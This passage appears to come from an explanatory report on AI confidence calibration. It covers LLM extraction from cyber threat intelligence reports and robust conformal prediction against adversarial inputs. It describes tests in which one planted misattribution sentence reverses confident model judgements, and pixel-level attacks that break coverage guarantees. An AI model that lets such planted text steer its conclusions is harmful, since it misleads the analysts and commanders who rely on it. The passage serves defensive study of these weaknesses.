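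Developers can also try to calibrate a model for poor evidence. *NOVA* (2026) addresses stated confidence in systems that answer from retrieved passages, some of which may be noisy. Such calibration could make an advisor appropriately less sure when its documents are poor, although its single confidence figure wouldn't show which passage had lowered it.

### Confidence in cyber threat intelligence

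Models can be used for cyber threat intelligence, the study of who attacks computer systems and how, which is much like other intelligence analysis. A model might read a long report on an attack and extract the name of the group responsible and the software flaw it used. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested this on 350 real reports averaging about 3,000 words. They measured calibration only for GPT-4o, using the probabilities it assigned to its text rather than its stated confidence.

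GPT-4o's calibration error ranged from 13% to 28% for different kinds of information, and showing it examples increased the error for all of them. Further training raised the error for identifying a campaign from 25% to 48%, but lowered the error for software flaws from 28% to 18%. Mezzi and colleagues excluded attackers who tamper with the reports, to show that there were serious problems even without tampering. A typical report mentions other groups and earlier attacks as background, and a model can easily confuse these with the attack in question.

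In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) repeated the task with newer models on reports from the same collection. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash typically stated confidence above 80%, but only 5% to 32% of what they extracted matched the answer key. GPT-6.1-Sol, a more powerful model, was also badly calibrated.

The scoring was strict because the key listed only the main groups, flaws and techniques for each attack. Qian estimates that 66% of the wrong items were things the report mentioned only as background, 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the key, and only 1% had no basis in the report. The models therefore rarely invented things, and a more generous key would make them look somewhat better calibrated. But if an analyst asks which group carried out an attack, a model that names one from the background section is still wrong.

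Qian then added one sentence that attributed something in the report to the wrong source. In 45 cases where the model had been highly confident, this reversed its judgement 96% to 100% of the time. Another test added a sentence about a fake software flaw and marked it as unrelated to the attack. The models still linked the flaw to the attack in up to 27% of cases.

The first result partly reflects the task, because a model asked to extract what a report says is correct to repeat the report's false attribution. Reading the model's confidence as the probability that the attribution is true would be a mistake. The second result is harder to excuse, because the report itself said the flaw was irrelevant.

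Confidence was still useful for deciding which items to check first. Qian asked the models the same question five times and ranked each item by how often it appeared. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash named groups, 50% of those in the top 30% of the ranking were correct, compared with 32% overall. The ranking would not protect against the added sentence, because the model would read the same sentence each time.

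### Guarantees that hold against a limited attacker

All these results come from particular models and attacks, and the next attack may be different. A method called conformal prediction instead reports a set of possible answers, with a mathematical guarantee that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

Suppose a model scores how well each label fits a satellite photograph, from 0 to 1. The correct label scored at least 0.2 on 90% of a large collection of past photographs. The method reports every label that scores at least 0.2 on a new photograph. If "launcher" scores 0.9 and "truck" scores 0.1, it reports only "launcher". The reported labels will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, apart from a small correction for the number of past photographs.

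*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate. A poor model just produces larger sets. But the guarantee requires the new photograph to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them. An adversary who alters the photograph breaks this assumption, and even changes too small for people to see can make the sets miss the right answer far more often.

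Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by assuming a limit on what the attacker can change. Suppose the attacker can alter the pixels only slightly, and no such alteration can move any label's score by more than 0.15. A correct label that scored at least 0.2 before the attack must still score at least 0.05 after it, so the method reports every label that scores at least 0.05. In the example, it reports both "launcher" and "truck". The guarantee holds, but the commander no longer learns anything from the set.

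Researchers have found ways to provide these guarantees with less computation or smaller prediction sets, each with its own assumptions. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes a method that needs only one randomly altered copy of each input. Its coverage guarantee holds on average over the random alterations, and an attacker can break it if those alterations are fixed. The protection comes partly from randomness that the attacker can't exploit, as it does for a forecaster who faces an adaptive adversary.

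Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the past cases before using them to set the threshold. The share of prediction sets that contain the right answer then changes predictably with the strength of that attack, and it stays close to the target over a range of attacks on new cases. Training the model on attacked examples also makes the sets smaller. The user still has to estimate how strong the real attack will be, and the share may drift from the target if the attack falls outside that range.

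Like calibration, the guarantee holds over a long run of cases rather than for any particular one, so the misses could include the only photograph that matters to the commander.

A limit on changed pixels at least has a clear meaning for a photograph, though an adversary with a convincing dummy launcher would not need to change any. A limit is much harder to justify for the radio message, because someone who controls the channel can send any message. Without a limit, a guarantee based on the message alone requires the advisor to report both "moved" and "not moved" every time.

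An organization may find it easier to justify a limit on how many sources the adversary controls. If five separate sensors monitor the port and the adversary can control at most one, when four report launchers, at least three of those reports come from sensors the adversary does not control. Those sensors could still be mistaken, and the limit could be wrong, but the commander can question an assumption about five sensors more easily than one about distances between images.
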